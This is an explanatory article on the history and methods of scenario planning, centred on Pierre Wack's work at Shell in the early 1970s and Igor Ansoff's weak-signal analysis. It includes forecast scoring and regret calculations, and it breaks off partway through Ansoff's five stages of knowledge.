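# Scenario planning and weak signals: the methods of Pierre Wack and Igor Ansoff and the evidence for them

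## Where scenario planning and weak-signal analysis came from

In scenario planning, an organisation writes several accounts of how the future could unfold and uses them to test and change its strategy. In weak-signal analysis, it looks for early, imprecise information about a coming threat or opportunity and follows a rule for how far to act on it. Both belong to strategic foresight, a family of organised practices for thinking about the long-term future. The French planner Pierre Wack and his colleague Ted Newland gave scenario planning its best-known form at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the early 1970s. Igor Ansoff, a Russian-American mathematician who became a professor of management, set out the idea of weak signals in 1975. All three were reacting to corporate planning that assumed the trends of the post-war decades would continue.

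### Planning by extrapolation

In the 1950s and 1960s, a large industrial company could sensibly plan by extrapolation, carrying past trends forward. Refineries and tankers took years to build, demand rose steadily, and the planner's main task was to have capacity ready in time. According to Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, Shell concentrated on physical expansion for ten years after the Second World War, then paid more attention to finance from 1955 to 1965, mostly project by project. In 1965 it introduced Unified Planning Machinery, a system that covered the whole chain from the oil well to the petrol station and looked six years ahead, the first year in detail and the next five in outline. Its designers had assumed, without quite realizing it, that the future would be "more of the same".

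In the early 1970s the oil industry, which had grown more steadily than any other major industry, met a discontinuity, a break with past trends that makes extrapolation fail. Economic forecasters had trouble too. Wack cites a review by Stephen McNees, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, of the record of the best-known American forecasters since 1970. They did well for more than half of the period but made large errors on four occasions, including the recession that began in 1973–74 and the one of 1982. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

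Wack thought forecasts were right more often than not, and that this made them dangerous, because a firm comes to rely on them and they fail at the turning point, when it needs them most. He did not think better forecasters would help, because too many forces work against getting the single right answer. His examples support a narrower conclusion, since he picked misses to make his point, and the most striking of them involve forecasts that gave one figure and no odds. An economist who had put the chance of a recession in 1982 at one in three would have made a different kind of statement, and there are ways to judge forecasts of that kind.

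### Forecasts, scenarios and odds

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, in a form that someone can score afterwards. When forecasters give probabilities, the first thing to check is calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives each of ten events an 80% chance is well calibrated at that level if eight of them happen.

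The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the squared error of probability forecasts. In its common form for yes-or-no events, the score for one forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average, and lower is better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not, so a forecaster who makes ten such forecasts and is right on eight averages 0.16. Anyone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

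Good calibration alone is not very useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. That forecaster's Brier score is 0.21, and one who could tell the wet days from the dry ones would get a lower, better score.

Scenarios are hard to score this way. If planners attach no probabilities to three scenarios and something like the second happens, there is no Brier score to compute. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way the future could unfold. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions and found more agreement than the field's complaints of confusion suggest. Scenarios are narratives about the future and about forces outside the organisation. They should be possible and plausible,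 and planners prepare them in sets, as real alternatives to one another. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, still describe the practice this way and say explicitly that it does not try to predict.

The case for leaving the probabilities out rests on the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Under risk, the odds are known, as with dice, or can be worked out from many similar cases, as with fire insurance. Under uncertainty, there are no such cases to work from. Shell's managers regularly decided whether to spend $5 million or $50 million on exploratory drilling without knowing what the drill would find. Wack called this a true uncertainty, but by Knight's test it is closer to risk, because the managers had geological theory, comparable rock structures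 and familiar ways of spreading their bets. They had no similar theory, comparisons or methods for judging what the governments of oil-producing countries would do next.

Many decision theorists don't accept Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. They hold that a person can put a probability on any event, if only by asking which bets on it they would take, and that scoring many such forecasts will show how good the probabilities were. On that view, a planner who refuses to give probabilities is withholding useful information.

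### Kahn and Berger

Modern scenario work began with weapons planning after 1945, when the US Department of Defense had to choose which systems to develop years before it could know whether they would work, under what political conditions it might use them, or what other countries would have built by then. Bradfield (2012), in *Scenario success criteria*, a doctoral thesis with a long history of the field, traces two techniques to this problem. Both came from the RAND Corporation, a research group that had grown out of a joint project of the Air Force and the Douglas Aircraft Company. The first, the Delphi technique, collects and reconciles the opinions of many experts. The second, systems analysis, simulates future environments so that planners can test policies in them.

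Herman Kahn, RAND's leading authority on civil defence, developed scenarios out of the second of these. He believed that military planning rested on wishful thinking, and he wrote accounts of an accidental nuclear war to show this. Most of this work was secret, so outsiders learned little of the method until he published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. A year later he founded the Hudson Institute and turned to social forecasting and public policy. *The Year 2000*, which he wrote with Anthony Wiener in 1967, brought the word "scenario" into the planning literature. Kahn and Wiener used it to mean a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and to the points where someone could decide differently. The word came from the film business. Spaniol and Rowland repeat one account that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough, and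 that Kahn liked its emphasis on making a story.

In France, the philosopher Gaston Berger founded the Centre d'Etudes Prospectives in the 1950s, after conventional forecasting had failed there repeatedly. He called his approach *la prospective*. Berger believed that people could create the future and that it was not already fixed, so he saw the planner's job as describing a desirable future in enough detail to guide politicians. Pierre Massé, who directed French economic planning, brought the approach into the national plan for 1960–65. Bertrand de Jouvenel, who joined Berger's centre in 1966, coined the word *futuribles* for possible futures and wrote "scientific utopias" with proposals for reaching them.

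### Wack's route to Shell's group planning

Shell's own experiment started small. In *Living in the Futures*, Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), who interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the company's scenario team, date its start to 1965, the same year as the Unified Planning Machinery. Jimmy Davidson, then head of economics and planning for exploration and production, put Newland in a cubicle on the eighteenth floor of the London headquarters and told him to think about the future. A study of the year 2000 followed, from which Shell's planners concluded that the oil industry could not keep expanding as it had and that the market would shift from favouring buyers to favouring sellers. The company then asked a dozen of its largest businesses to look fifteen years ahead.

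Wack worked at Shell Française, where he became head of planning. He had been a magazine editor and was interested in Eastern philosophy and mysticism. He and his colleagues knew Kahn's work and tried applying it to France, where it was uncertain how much natural gas would be available and whether the government would open up an oil market that it ran in favour of national companies. Two possible outcomes for each uncertainty gave four scenarios. Wack was unimpressed, because combining obvious uncertainties produced obvious and conflicting strategies and didn't help anyone make decisions.

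Davidson, by then head of planning for the whole group, brought Wack to London around 1971 to win the attention of Shell's most senior executives. Newland and another colleague, Henk Alkema, had already prepared the first oil-price scenarios, which suggests that Wack joined an existing effort. His contribution was largely a way of making managers listen. The magazine strategy+business calls him the father of scenario planning, a title that other writers give to Kahn. He directed the group's business environment division until 1981, through the 1973 oil crisis and the scenarios that made the team famous. He died in 1997.

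### Three schools, and how far they spread

Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005) sorted the many scenario procedures into three schools in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, and most later writers have kept the division. Intuitive logics, the qualitative school that grew from Shell's practice, builds plausible stories through discussion and judgement. The probabilistic school extrapolates past data, then adjusts the projection for events that could disturb it. It uses experts' estimates of how likely each event is and, in some versions, of how one event changes the odds of another. The prospective school, which grew from Berger's work, works towards a preferred future. Since the 1970s, Michel Godet has added computer programs for finding the key variables and analysing the main actors' strategies.

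Intuitive logics became the dominant approach. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a US government report from about 2003, which estimated that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed derived from Shell's process. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, regret this because most practitioners do not know that more than two dozen other techniques exist. Consultants usually sell a two-by-two matrix under Shell's name. The user picks two uncertainties, gives each two outcomes, and writes a story for each of the four combinations. Bishop and his co-authors credit the matrix to Wack. Wilkinson and Kupers say that it was never central at Shell, and that Peter Schwartz, who ran the scenario team in the early 1980s, later promoted it at the consultancy Global Business Network. Wack's own account supports Wilkinson and Kupers, because the French trial that he found so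 unhelpful had exactly this layout. A test of the matrix therefore doesn't necessarily test Wack's method.

Firms took up scenarios after shocks. Linneman and Klein, whose surveys Bradfield summarises, found that the number of American firms using them doubled in the two years after the 1973 oil crisis and more than doubled again between 1977 and 1981. The typical user was large, planned ten or more years ahead, and worked in a capital-intensive industry such as oil, chemicals or aerospace. Malaska (1985), in *Multiple scenario approach and strategic behaviour in European companies*, found similar interest among large firms in Western Europe. Use seems to have fallen in the 1980s, which some reviewers blamed on methods that had grown too complicated and others on planners who had made them too simple.

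The consultancy Bain has tracked management tools since 1993. Its researchers reported in Harvard Business Review that satisfaction with scenario and contingency planning was low that year, ranking fifteenth out of 25 tools, and that use rose abruptly after the attacks of September 2001. Academic interest grew at about the same time. *Directions in Scenario Planning Literature* (Amorim Varum and Melo, 2010) collects 101 articles from the years up to 2006, about 70% of which appeared after 2000. The most recent adoption figure is in a press release from the Association for Financial Professionals, an American professional body, titled *AFP Survey Reveals Structured Scenario Planning Separates Top-Performing Corporate Finance Teams* (2026).

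| Year | Who answered | What they reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Fortune 1000 industrial firms | Use of scenarios | 46% (over 75% in the Fortune 100) | Linneman and Klein, in Bradfield |
| 1993 | Firms in Bain's survey | Formal scenario and contingency planning | 38% | Harvard Business Review |
| 2011 | Firms in Bain's survey | Expected use of scenario planning that year | 65% | Wilkinson and Kupers |
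| 2025 | 332 corporate finance practitioners worldwide | "Structured scenario planning" | 38% | Association for Financial Professionals |

These percentages do not form a trend, because each row covers different people who were asked about different things. The association's definition, considering a range of circumstances and projecting the outcomes, would include a finance team that runs its budget under three sets of assumptions but has never written a story about the future. Bradfield also doubts the survey figures for the 2000s, because without an agreed definition respondents may each have had something different in mind. A rush to buy a method after a crisis suggests that managers are worried, but it doesn't show that the method works.

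### Ansoff's route to strategic surprise

Ansoff came to the problem as a professional planner. *The Ansoff archive* (Puyt, Antoniou and Caputo, 2024) outlines his career. He was born in Vladivostok in 1918, received a doctorate in mathematics from Brown University in 1948 and went to RAND, Kahn's employer, where he worked on the acquisition of technology and weapons for the Air Force. He then joined the planning department of the aircraft maker Lockheed to find businesses for the company to diversify into, which he compared to "playing chess with companies". The Ansoff matrix of 1957 dates from this period. It sorts a firm's options for growth by whether its products and its markets are old or new. By the time his book *Corporate Strategy* came out in 1965, he had left for a university post at Carnegie. He later became founding dean of the management school at Vanderbilt University, moved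 to Europe in 1975, returned to the United States in 1983 and died in 2002.

Over these years Ansoff's focus shifted from how firms choose a strategy to how they cope when their surroundings change faster than their plans. In his later work he graded a firm's environment on five levels of turbulence. Up to the third level, a firm can plan well enough by extrapolating from past success. At the fourth and fifth, it meets risks it has not seen before and needs ways to handle single issues and outright surprises in real time, outside the yearly planning round. Ansoff held that a firm profits most when the boldness of its strategy and the responsiveness of its management both match the turbulence around it, which means that a firm in quiet surroundings can be too bold.

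Wack would have agreed about the turbulence, but he saw the problem in how managers understood their business. Each manager has a mental model, a working picture of how the business world operates, and interprets new facts through it until something forces a change. Wack held that even good scenarios are not enough unless they make decision makers rebuild that model, which would then lead to different decisions. Ansoff wanted to regulate when a firm starts to act on a vague warning and how far it commits itself while the warning is still vague. In his approach, which he called graduated response, the firm commits more as its information improves. For Ansoff, a firm whose managers understood everything could still fail by moving too late, or by spending too much too soon.

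## Wack's scenario method at Shell

Wack published his method after he had left Shell, in two Harvard Business Review articles in the autumn of 1985, *Uncharted Waters Ahead* and *Shooting the Rapids*. He recounts how his team produced several sets of scenarios between 1970 and 1973, found that managers did little with most of them, and changed the design each time. Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art of re-perceiving*, notes that the two articles are among the most cited in the field and that little empirical research has followed them up.

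### The French trial

The 1970 trial at Shell Française used four scenarios, which combined different possibilities for the supply of natural gas with different possibilities for the government's oil policy. Gas was then the only fuel that could compete with oil, and France might have to open its oil market to conform to European Community policy.

One difficulty was the workload, which would have almost quadrupled if the team had described each scenario in as much detail as a normal Shell plan. The team later built flexible simulation models and brought in specialists who could assess an alternative quickly. The larger difficulty was that nobody could act on the scenarios. A manager who is told to invest little in France if gas is plentiful and the market is closed, but a lot if gas is scarce and the market is open, still doesn't know how much to invest.

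Wack called such scenarios "first-generation". They quantify the possible outcomes of obvious uncertainties, such as an oil price of $20 or $40 a barrel in ten years. He wanted "decision scenarios", which planners can write only after they have studied how the uncertainties are connected and which outcomes are impossible. He still thought the first stage necessary, because his team noticed while working on the French uncertainties that some things they had thought uncertain were already settled.

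### Predetermined elements

Wack used the term "predetermined element" for an event that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. His example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper basin of the Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain knows that something extraordinary will happen within two days at Rishikesh, at the foot of the Himalayas, three or four days later at Allahabad, and two days after that at Benares. Rain that has already fallen therefore gives the people of Benares about a week's warning.

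Wack wrote that, strictly speaking, a planner can forecast the future only when all of its elements are predetermined, which they seldom are. The rest are critical uncertainties, factors that matter greatly to the decision and whose outcome is open. Every scenario in a set includes the predetermined elements, and the scenarios differ in how the critical uncertainties turn out. Thomas Chermack and Laura Coons, who studied Wack's private papers, concluded that planners uncover the true uncertainties by identifying what is predetermined. According to a summary by Futurescreening (2015), they also found that Wack did not regard changing one figure at a time, such as market demand, as scenario planning, because in the real world other things always change with it.

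Most of the method's promise, and much of its risk, comes from claiming that some events "almost certainly will" happen. Consequences in business are less certain than water running downhill because they usually depend on people who could choose differently. Wack warned that errors in studies of the future usually come from poor observation rather than poor reasoning.

### Why the producers would hold back oil

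Shell decided to try scenarios at head office in 1971 and kept its old planning system running alongside them for the first year. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, the team finished the first formal round in November. In all four scenarios, the governments of the oil-producing countries took more money per barrel after 1975, when the Teheran Agreement on their share was due for renegotiation.

| 1971 scenario | What the planners assumed |
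|---|---|
| I | No surprises; taken almost whole from the old planning system |
| II | Producer governments triple their take, which lowers economic growth and demand for oil |
| III | Growth at half the rate of scenario I, with economic nationalism and protective tariffs |
| IV | More demand for coal and nuclear energy at the expense of oil |

Wack included the surprise-free scenario on purpose. He thought such a future rarely happened, but managers who cannot find their own outlook in a set of scenarios are likely to feel threatened and reject all of them. The four scenarios were internally consistent and covered a wide range, so they met most definitions of a good set. But Shell's top managers could do no more with them than their French colleagues had done with their own scenarios.

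The planners then went through the oil exporters one by one and asked what each government would want if it followed its own interests. In Iran, they expected the industry to find more oil than it pumped for five years and less than it pumped for the next five. In all four scenarios, the number of years Iran's reserves would last fell quickly. A government in that position would stop trying to increase sales and seek a higher price instead. Wack added that he and his colleagues would have done the same if they were Iranian.

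Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but a different reason to limit production. The oil companies' logic implied that it would produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985. In every scenario except the low-growth one, that would bring in more money than the government could usefully spend, and the surplus would lose value to inflation in foreign banks. In February 1972 a trade newsletter quoted the Saudi oil minister, Sheikh Yamani, as saying that leaving crude in the ground was far more profitable than depositing the money.

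The team classified the oil exporters by the size of their reserves and by their "absorptive capacity", meaning how much oil income they could spend productively. Algeria, Venezuela and Indonesia had uses for the money but limited reserves. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi had ample reserves but limited uses for the money, and Libya and Qatar were short of both. No country had both ample reserves and an ample capacity to spend. If Indonesia, with its large population, had owned Saudi Arabia's oil, supply might have kept up with the growth in demand that Shell was planning for.

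Demand for oil imports was about to rise much faster than before. It had long grown by about one million barrels a day each year, and then by about two million. In the United States, domestic oil output had peaked, natural gas production levelled off in 1972, and there were too few nuclear plants to make up the difference. Japan's economy was growing by 11% or 12% a year and its demand for oil by about 20%.

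Wack concluded that a disruption of the oil supply was predetermined. Most producers would reach the technical limit of their capacity by 1976, and others would not want to pump more. The planners did not know when the disruption would come, how far prices would rise, or how companies and governments would respond. Wack's argument is much stronger than an extrapolation because it explains why the trend had to end, and Yamani's remark gives it some independent support. But it depends on a judgment about what governments would see as their interest, which is less certain than a flood at Benares after rain in the Himalayas.

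### The two families of 1972

In September 1972 the team presented six new scenarios to top management, in two families of three. (Wilkinson and Kupers date what appears to be the same set to January 1973.) The A scenarios all included the disruption, which the planners placed at the 1975 renegotiation, but differed in what happened next. In A1 private enterprise solved the problem. In A2 the governments of the consuming countries stepped in, with subsidies for the industry and limits on consumption. In A3 nobody solved it in time, and an energy crisis followed.

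The planners did not believe in the B family. They wrote it for managers who assumed that Shell should keep exploring, building refineries, ordering tankers and expanding its markets. Each B scenario assumed there would be enough oil, and the planners spelled out what else would have to be true. B1 needed ten years of low economic growth, though a boom was visibly starting and no elected government would tolerate the unemployment. In B2 the world muddled through because producers and consumers behaved with great foresight. Wack admitted that he couldn't justify B2 rationally, but he included it because the worst outcome does not always happen.

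B3 was the "three miracles" scenario, in which oil supply was so high that nothing had to change. The first miracle was geological. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding the reserves needed for 1985 at 30% in each oil province taken singly. The company needed all of them to succeed at once. For three provinces whose results are independent of one another, the chance is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027,

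or 2.7%, about one in 37. With a fourth province it falls below 1%. Wack himself gave no combined figure and wrote only that the chance was very small. The 2.7% depends on independence, which is doubtful, since a better drilling technique or a higher oil price would improve the odds everywhere. If the provinces always succeeded or failed together, the chance would still be 30%. The true figure lies somewhere between, presumably nearer the low end, because the geology of Alaska has little to do with that of Africa.

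Even with the finds, the scenario required 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa, and 6 million from Alaska and Canada. The second miracle was that the producing countries would willingly run down their reserves to suit their customers and bank the proceeds. The third was that the world would never need spare capacity to cope with a war in the Middle East, a natural disaster or an unexpected peak in demand. If the second and third miracles each had an even chance, which is generous, the chance of all three would be 0.027 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.7%.

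The planners used probabilities effectively here, although they assigned none to whole scenarios, a choice that decision theorists dispute. They also shifted the burden of proof by showing managers who thought the disruption far-fetched what would have to happen to avoid it. Wack thought this was why top management paid attention. Management decided to use scenario planning in the central offices and the larger operating companies, and to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries informally about what the team saw coming. *The man who saw the future*, a profile of Wack in strategy+business, reports that the planners warned in 1972 and early 1973 that oil could rise from about $2 a barrel to as much as $10.

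Wack later called the set clumsy. He thought six scenarios were far too many, and they had no names to show managers what drove each one. He opened *Shooting the Rapids* with a similar complaint about six scenarios by a well-known futurist, which he had found beautifully written but "impenetrable". Wilkinson and Kupers report that by the mid-1970s Shell's planners usually wrote three scenarios, but managers tended to take the middle one as the best guess, and from 1989 the norm was two.

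### The manager's mental model

The next level of managers listened to the 1972 scenarios with interest, but most of them did not change how they worked. Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He remarked that a vacuum cleaner is mostly heat and noise and only about 40% effective, and that studies of the future are even less effective, particularly when they point to an economic disruption.

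Wack decided that he should have been aiming at managers' mental models, which he called "microcosms". Managers choose among the courses of action that exist in their models, and good judgement means having a model that matches the real world, the "macrocosm". People in a company also share a model. During a sabbatical year in Japan, Wack found that Nippon Steel saw the steel market differently from the French steelmaker Usinor, and that each behaved rationally given its view. A Harvard Business Review survey from early 1971 recorded the view common among American executives, who expected inflation of nearly 4½% a year in the 1970s and thought a recession worse than that of 1960–61 unlikely.

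From then on, the team tried to change how Shell's decision makers saw the world, and no longer considered a well-documented report on the future enough. The planners could help break down the old view, but the managers had to build the new one themselves from whatever they found relevant in the scenarios. The planners therefore had to know what the managers worried about. Whenever managers ignored a set of scenarios in later years, Wack found that his team had not addressed their deepest concerns. He also wanted the scenarios to stretch the managers' thinking, but not too far. Wilkinson and Kupers quote him comparing the task to feeding a goldfish, which has to be able to reach the bread.

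A change in a manager's mental model is harder to check than a forecast. Wack judged it by how managers talked and what they decided, but he was also the person who had set out to change their thinking.

### The rapids

For the 1973 scenarios, the team made the disruption its surprise-free case. It dropped the B family because economies were booming and the three miracles looked no likelier than before. Wack compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. The calm water upstream was the traditional oil business, "the rapids" were the disruption, and beyond them was a new habitat in which the company would have to live. The planners wrote that prices would rise rapidly in the 1970s and that producers would limit output for political reasons. By the definitions used earlier, this was a forecast without a date or an amount, and the scenarios described what might follow from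 it.

What happened next would depend on how governments reacted, so the team described two pure types of response, one in which governments left the adjustment to the market and one in which they directed it. Every country would mix the two, but the planners expected West Germany to lean towards the market and France towards direction. The team worked out taxes, prices, regulation and the development of other fuels under each type.

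Several predetermined elements were common to all the scenarios. Other fuels could not become available in large quantities before the 1980s, even with a wartime effort. Accidents and political incidents were bound to happen in the oil business. For some years, a higher price would bring less oil to market, because exporters that already had more money than they could spend would have even less reason to pump.

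Many managers still wanted to expand, so the team wrote two "phantom" scenarios for them, which it considered illusions. The disruption came five years late in one and fifteen years late in the other. Shell typically needed about five years to bring a new facility into service and about fifteen to pay off its cost. Such a delay would have required either an oil discovery on the scale of the Middle East, in a country that could spend the income, or the seizure of oil-producing countries by their customers. The planners ruled out both.

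The phantom scenarios allowed Shell to measure regret, which is how much worse a company's choice turned out than the best choice in hindsight. In an example with invented figures, if Shell keeps building refineries and the shock comes on time, it ends up $100 million worse off than if it had held back. If it holds back and the shock is late, it loses $30 million in sales over five years or $80 million over fifteen.

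| | Shock on time | 5 years late | 15 years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from holding back | 0 | $30 million | $80 million |
| Regret from building as usual | $100 million | 0 | 0 |

Shell's largest possible regret is $80 million if it holds back and $100 million if it builds. A manager who wants to minimise the largest possible regret will therefore hold back, without having to estimate how likely the shock is. If the fifteen-year figure were $150 million, the same rule would favour building. The calculation is only as reliable as its estimates, but it gave a sceptical manager a way to consider being wrong in either direction.

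The team also explained what the scenarios meant for each part of the company. It told managers in exploration and production that they were about to lose most of their concessions. It told managers in refining, shipping and sales that they would soon be in a low-growth industry, with demand growing more slowly than the economy after decades of growing faster. When demand was growing rapidly, a company that overbuilt could wait a year or two for the market to catch up, but that would no longer work. Because the shock would affect each country differently, head office could no longer give all its operating companies the same strategy. The planners also ran three simulations, with the shock coming before, during and after a downturn in the business cycle. These simulations led Shell to prepare for a worse slump than it otherwise would have.

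Wack considered the 1973 scenarios a success. He also wrote that the events of October, when the oil embargo began, soon convinced any managers who still had doubts. It is therefore difficult to credit the scenarios with changing managers' mental models, since an embargo would have changed most oil executives' minds anyway.

### From scenarios to options

Wack thought scenarios were worth little until they led managers to new choices. Before he left Shell, according to strategy+business, he spent a year travelling to look for ways to make scenarios more effective, and came back with a cryptic diagram that he labelled "the gentle art of reperceiving". It combines scenarios with a study of the company's competitive position and strategic vision, and leads from these to options. By vision he meant an ability to ask the right questions and to be amazed, and he did not think a chief executive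 could hand it down. He compared a company to an animal that prospers in a particular habitat, so its managers have to find out which of its capabilities will suit future conditions. Shell organised workshops around the diagram, but they did not last.

### The procedure that became standard

Later teachers of scenario planning turned Wack's method into a sequence of steps. Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View* (1991) is the best-known source. Kees van der Heijden, who took over Shell's scenario team in 1988, and Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher who wrote about Shell's methods with him, taught their own versions. Training manuals such as the Asian Productivity Organization's *Strategic Foresight Scenario Planning* (2019) use much the same order. An invented example can illustrate the steps. A ferry company has to decide whether to order two new ships for an island route.

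1. Agree on the decision and how far ahead to look. Planners usually interview the managers first. Van der Heijden made this standard at Shell, and his successor, Joseph Jaworski, held more than a hundred interviews of three or four hours each. The ferry company's ships will last thirty years, so it looks thirty years ahead.
2. List the driving forces outside the company that could affect the decision, such as population, technology, the economy and politics.
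3. Separate the trends that are already under way from the uncertainties. Schoemaker builds his scenarios from both in *Scenario Planning*, his article of 1995 in MIT Sloan Management Review. The islanders are ageing, and that belongs in every scenario.
4. Rank the uncertainties by how much they matter to the decision and how open they are, and choose the top two. For the ferry company these are whether the government builds a bridge and whether it taxes marine fuel heavily.
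5. Cross the two in a grid. Its four cells hold the starting points for four scenarios: bridge and high tax, bridge and low tax, no bridge and high tax, no bridge and low tax.
6. Turn each cell into a story with a memorable name. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, advises planners to take one cell at a time, describe the world in which the two forces meet, and then bring in the other forces from the list.
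7. Try out the company's plans in each story. A robust strategy is one that performs acceptably in all or most of the scenarios considered. Ordering one ship now, with an option on another, might qualify, while ordering two would be ruinous if the bridge opened.
8. Choose indicators that would show early on which story was coming true, such as a budget for surveying the seabed, and keep watching them.

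In *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*, van der Heijden compares trying out a strategy in step 7 to testing a model aircraft in a wind tunnel, with the scenarios as the conditions it has to fly in. Engineers do not test for every imaginable condition, and he would likewise leave out a worldwide nuclear war, which is possible but useless as a planning assumption for most firms. Each aircraft design needs its own tests, and he thinks scenarios written for somebody else are seldom useful for the same reason. Designers also keep the tunnel available after the first flight. *Plotting Your Scenarios* (Schwartz and Ogilvy, 1998) also separates the strategy from its surroundings. It says a scenario describes an environment in which today's decisions may play out, and is neither a prediction nor a strategy.

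### The grid and its defenders

A team that picks two familiar uncertainties in a workshop and gives each a high and a low value has produced first-generation scenarios by Wack's definition, as the planners of the French trial did. If Shell's planners had done this in 1972, with "oil supply disrupted" and "oil supply not disrupted" at the two ends of one axis, two of the four scenarios would have implied that managers could carry on as usual, and the planners would have discarded the main result of their work on the producers. But planners can be wrong about what is predetermined. If they are, the grid still includes a scenario in which the expected event does not happen, whereas every scenario in a set like Shell's main ones of 1973 contains the same mistake.

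*The current state of scenario development* notes that the grid's two dimensions are very few, and that the grid is the smallest case of a more general technique that allows any number of uncertainties with any number of outcomes. Most people still prefer the grid because five uncertainties with three outcomes each already give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The arts and research network FoAM, in *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, finds that the grid's stories tend to be evocative but unsurprising, closer to caricatures of the present than to new futures. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, found that users of the grid read it in two ways. Some treat each axis as a switch that is on or off, and others as a scale from less to more. With switches it is easy to end up with one good future, one bad one and two in between.

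The grid's defenders say that it is affordable and does lead to decisions. Andy Hines, who co-wrote the 2007 survey of scenario techniques, accepts that the grid's popularity made people forget Wack's two stages. But Schwartz's firm, Global Business Network, followed its scenarios with a workshop on what they implied for the client, which linked even exploratory stories to the client's decisions. One set of scenarios also costs less than two, and few clients have Shell's budget. Hines adds that companies may still write decision scenarios and keep them private. He would bring back the two stages for large, prominent projects. FoAM finds the grid simple enough for a novice to run, and observes that cutting a long list to two uncertainties sometimes reveals the core of a problem.

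This answers Wack's complaint that managers could not use first-generation scenarios, at least where the workshop on implications is serious, but not his complaint that the uncertainties in them were obvious. He objected to planners who stopped at the uncertainties they had started with, not to the diagram itself, and his own classification of the oil exporters is easily drawn as a two-by-two. A team that spends months finding out what is already settled can put the remaining uncertainties into a grid without losing much, but teams often skip that work. Napier Collyns, who worked with Wack at Shell and helped to found Global Business Network, told strategy+business that Shell's insights had come from years of research and repeated rewriting. The magazine's writer added that the method had since become just another workshop of three or four days.

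### What its advocates claim

Wack and his successors make several claims for scenario planning, and some are much easier to test than others.

- Planners who look for predetermined elements can see some discontinuities coming that people who extrapolate will miss.
- Managers who work through good scenarios change their mental models, and then make different decisions. Wack cared about this most.
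- Scenarios help a company to understand its risks and to discover options it did not know it had. In a passage that Rohrbeck Heger's *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019) quotes, Wack called the discovery of options the more important of the two in the long run.
- Building scenarios reduces overconfidence and tunnel vision, according to Schoemaker. This is a claim about individual judgement, so psychologists can test it in an experiment.
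- Companies that test their plans against several scenarios end up with strategies that are more robust and more flexible. Chermack and colleagues still make this case in 2026, and add that the people who take part come to trust one another more.
- A shared set of stories allows the parts of a large company to decide separately without pulling in different directions. Wack reported that Shell's companies from Finland to New Zealand knew what "the rapids" meant.
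- When a crisis comes, managers who have already thought through something like it adapt faster, even if the details are different.

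## Ansoff's weak signals and graduated response

Finding Wack's predetermined elements took long research that few firms could afford. Ansoff asked what a firm can usefully do while its managers still know very little. He set out his answer in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), turned it into an organisational routine in a 1980 article, and expanded both in the book *Implanting Strategic Management* (1984).

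### Too late or too vague

Ansoff blamed two delays for companies being caught by surprise. Managers noticed threats and opportunities too late to respond well, and the corporate planning cycle was too slow for fast-moving events. Surprises had overtaken many companies from the early 1950s on, and Fortune magazine published a book about them, *Corporations in Crisis*. Commentators said these companies had lacked modern forecasting and planning systems, but Ansoff pointed out that most of the firms caught by the oil crisis had such systems.

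Before proposing anything, a planner normally wants to know what a threat is, when it will arrive and how much damage it will do. Ansoff called information this specific a strong signal, and it often comes too late to use. But a manager who acts earlier, on a vague warning, cannot write a budget or set a deadline, because nobody yet knows what the firm is preparing for.

Suppose a plastics maker needs 18 months to convert its main plant from oil to natural gas, but will learn only six months in advance exactly what will happen to its oil supply. If it waits for that information before starting the conversion, it will be exposed to any disruption for a year, however good its plan is.

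Military planners have the same problem. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) argues that the idea of an unambiguous warning gives policymakers a false sense of security, using the attack on Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War of October 1973 as examples. The Yom Kippur War also set off the oil embargo, so both generals and oil buyers were surprised that month.

Ansoff saw two ways for a firm to prepare for surprises. It can get better at managing crises, like a fire brigade, or it can make surprises rarer by dealing with threats beforehand. He concentrated on the second, and changed the usual order of planning. Arnold (1981), in *Strategische Unternehmensführung und das Konzept der "Schwachen Signale"*, an early German critique, explains that conventional planning starts from a decision and looks for the information it requires, whereas Ansoff started from whatever information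 the firm had and asked which decisions it already made feasible.

### Five stages of knowledge

Ansoff defined weak signals as "imprecise early indications about impending impactful events" (quoted in Haji Kazemi, Andersen and Krane, *A Review on Possible Approaches for Detecting Early Warning Signs in Projects*). He divided the progression from vague to precise information into five stages, which he called states of ignorance. They apply to opportunities as well as threats.

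1. **Sense of threat.** Managers are convinced that some discontinuity is coming, but cannot say where it will come from.
2. **Source known.** They know which part of the firm's surroundings it will come from, such as a technology or a group of governments.
3. **Threat concrete.** They can describe the threat itself, including roughly how serious it will be and when it will arrive.
4. **Response concrete.** They know what the firm could do about it, and can draw up a programme and a budget.
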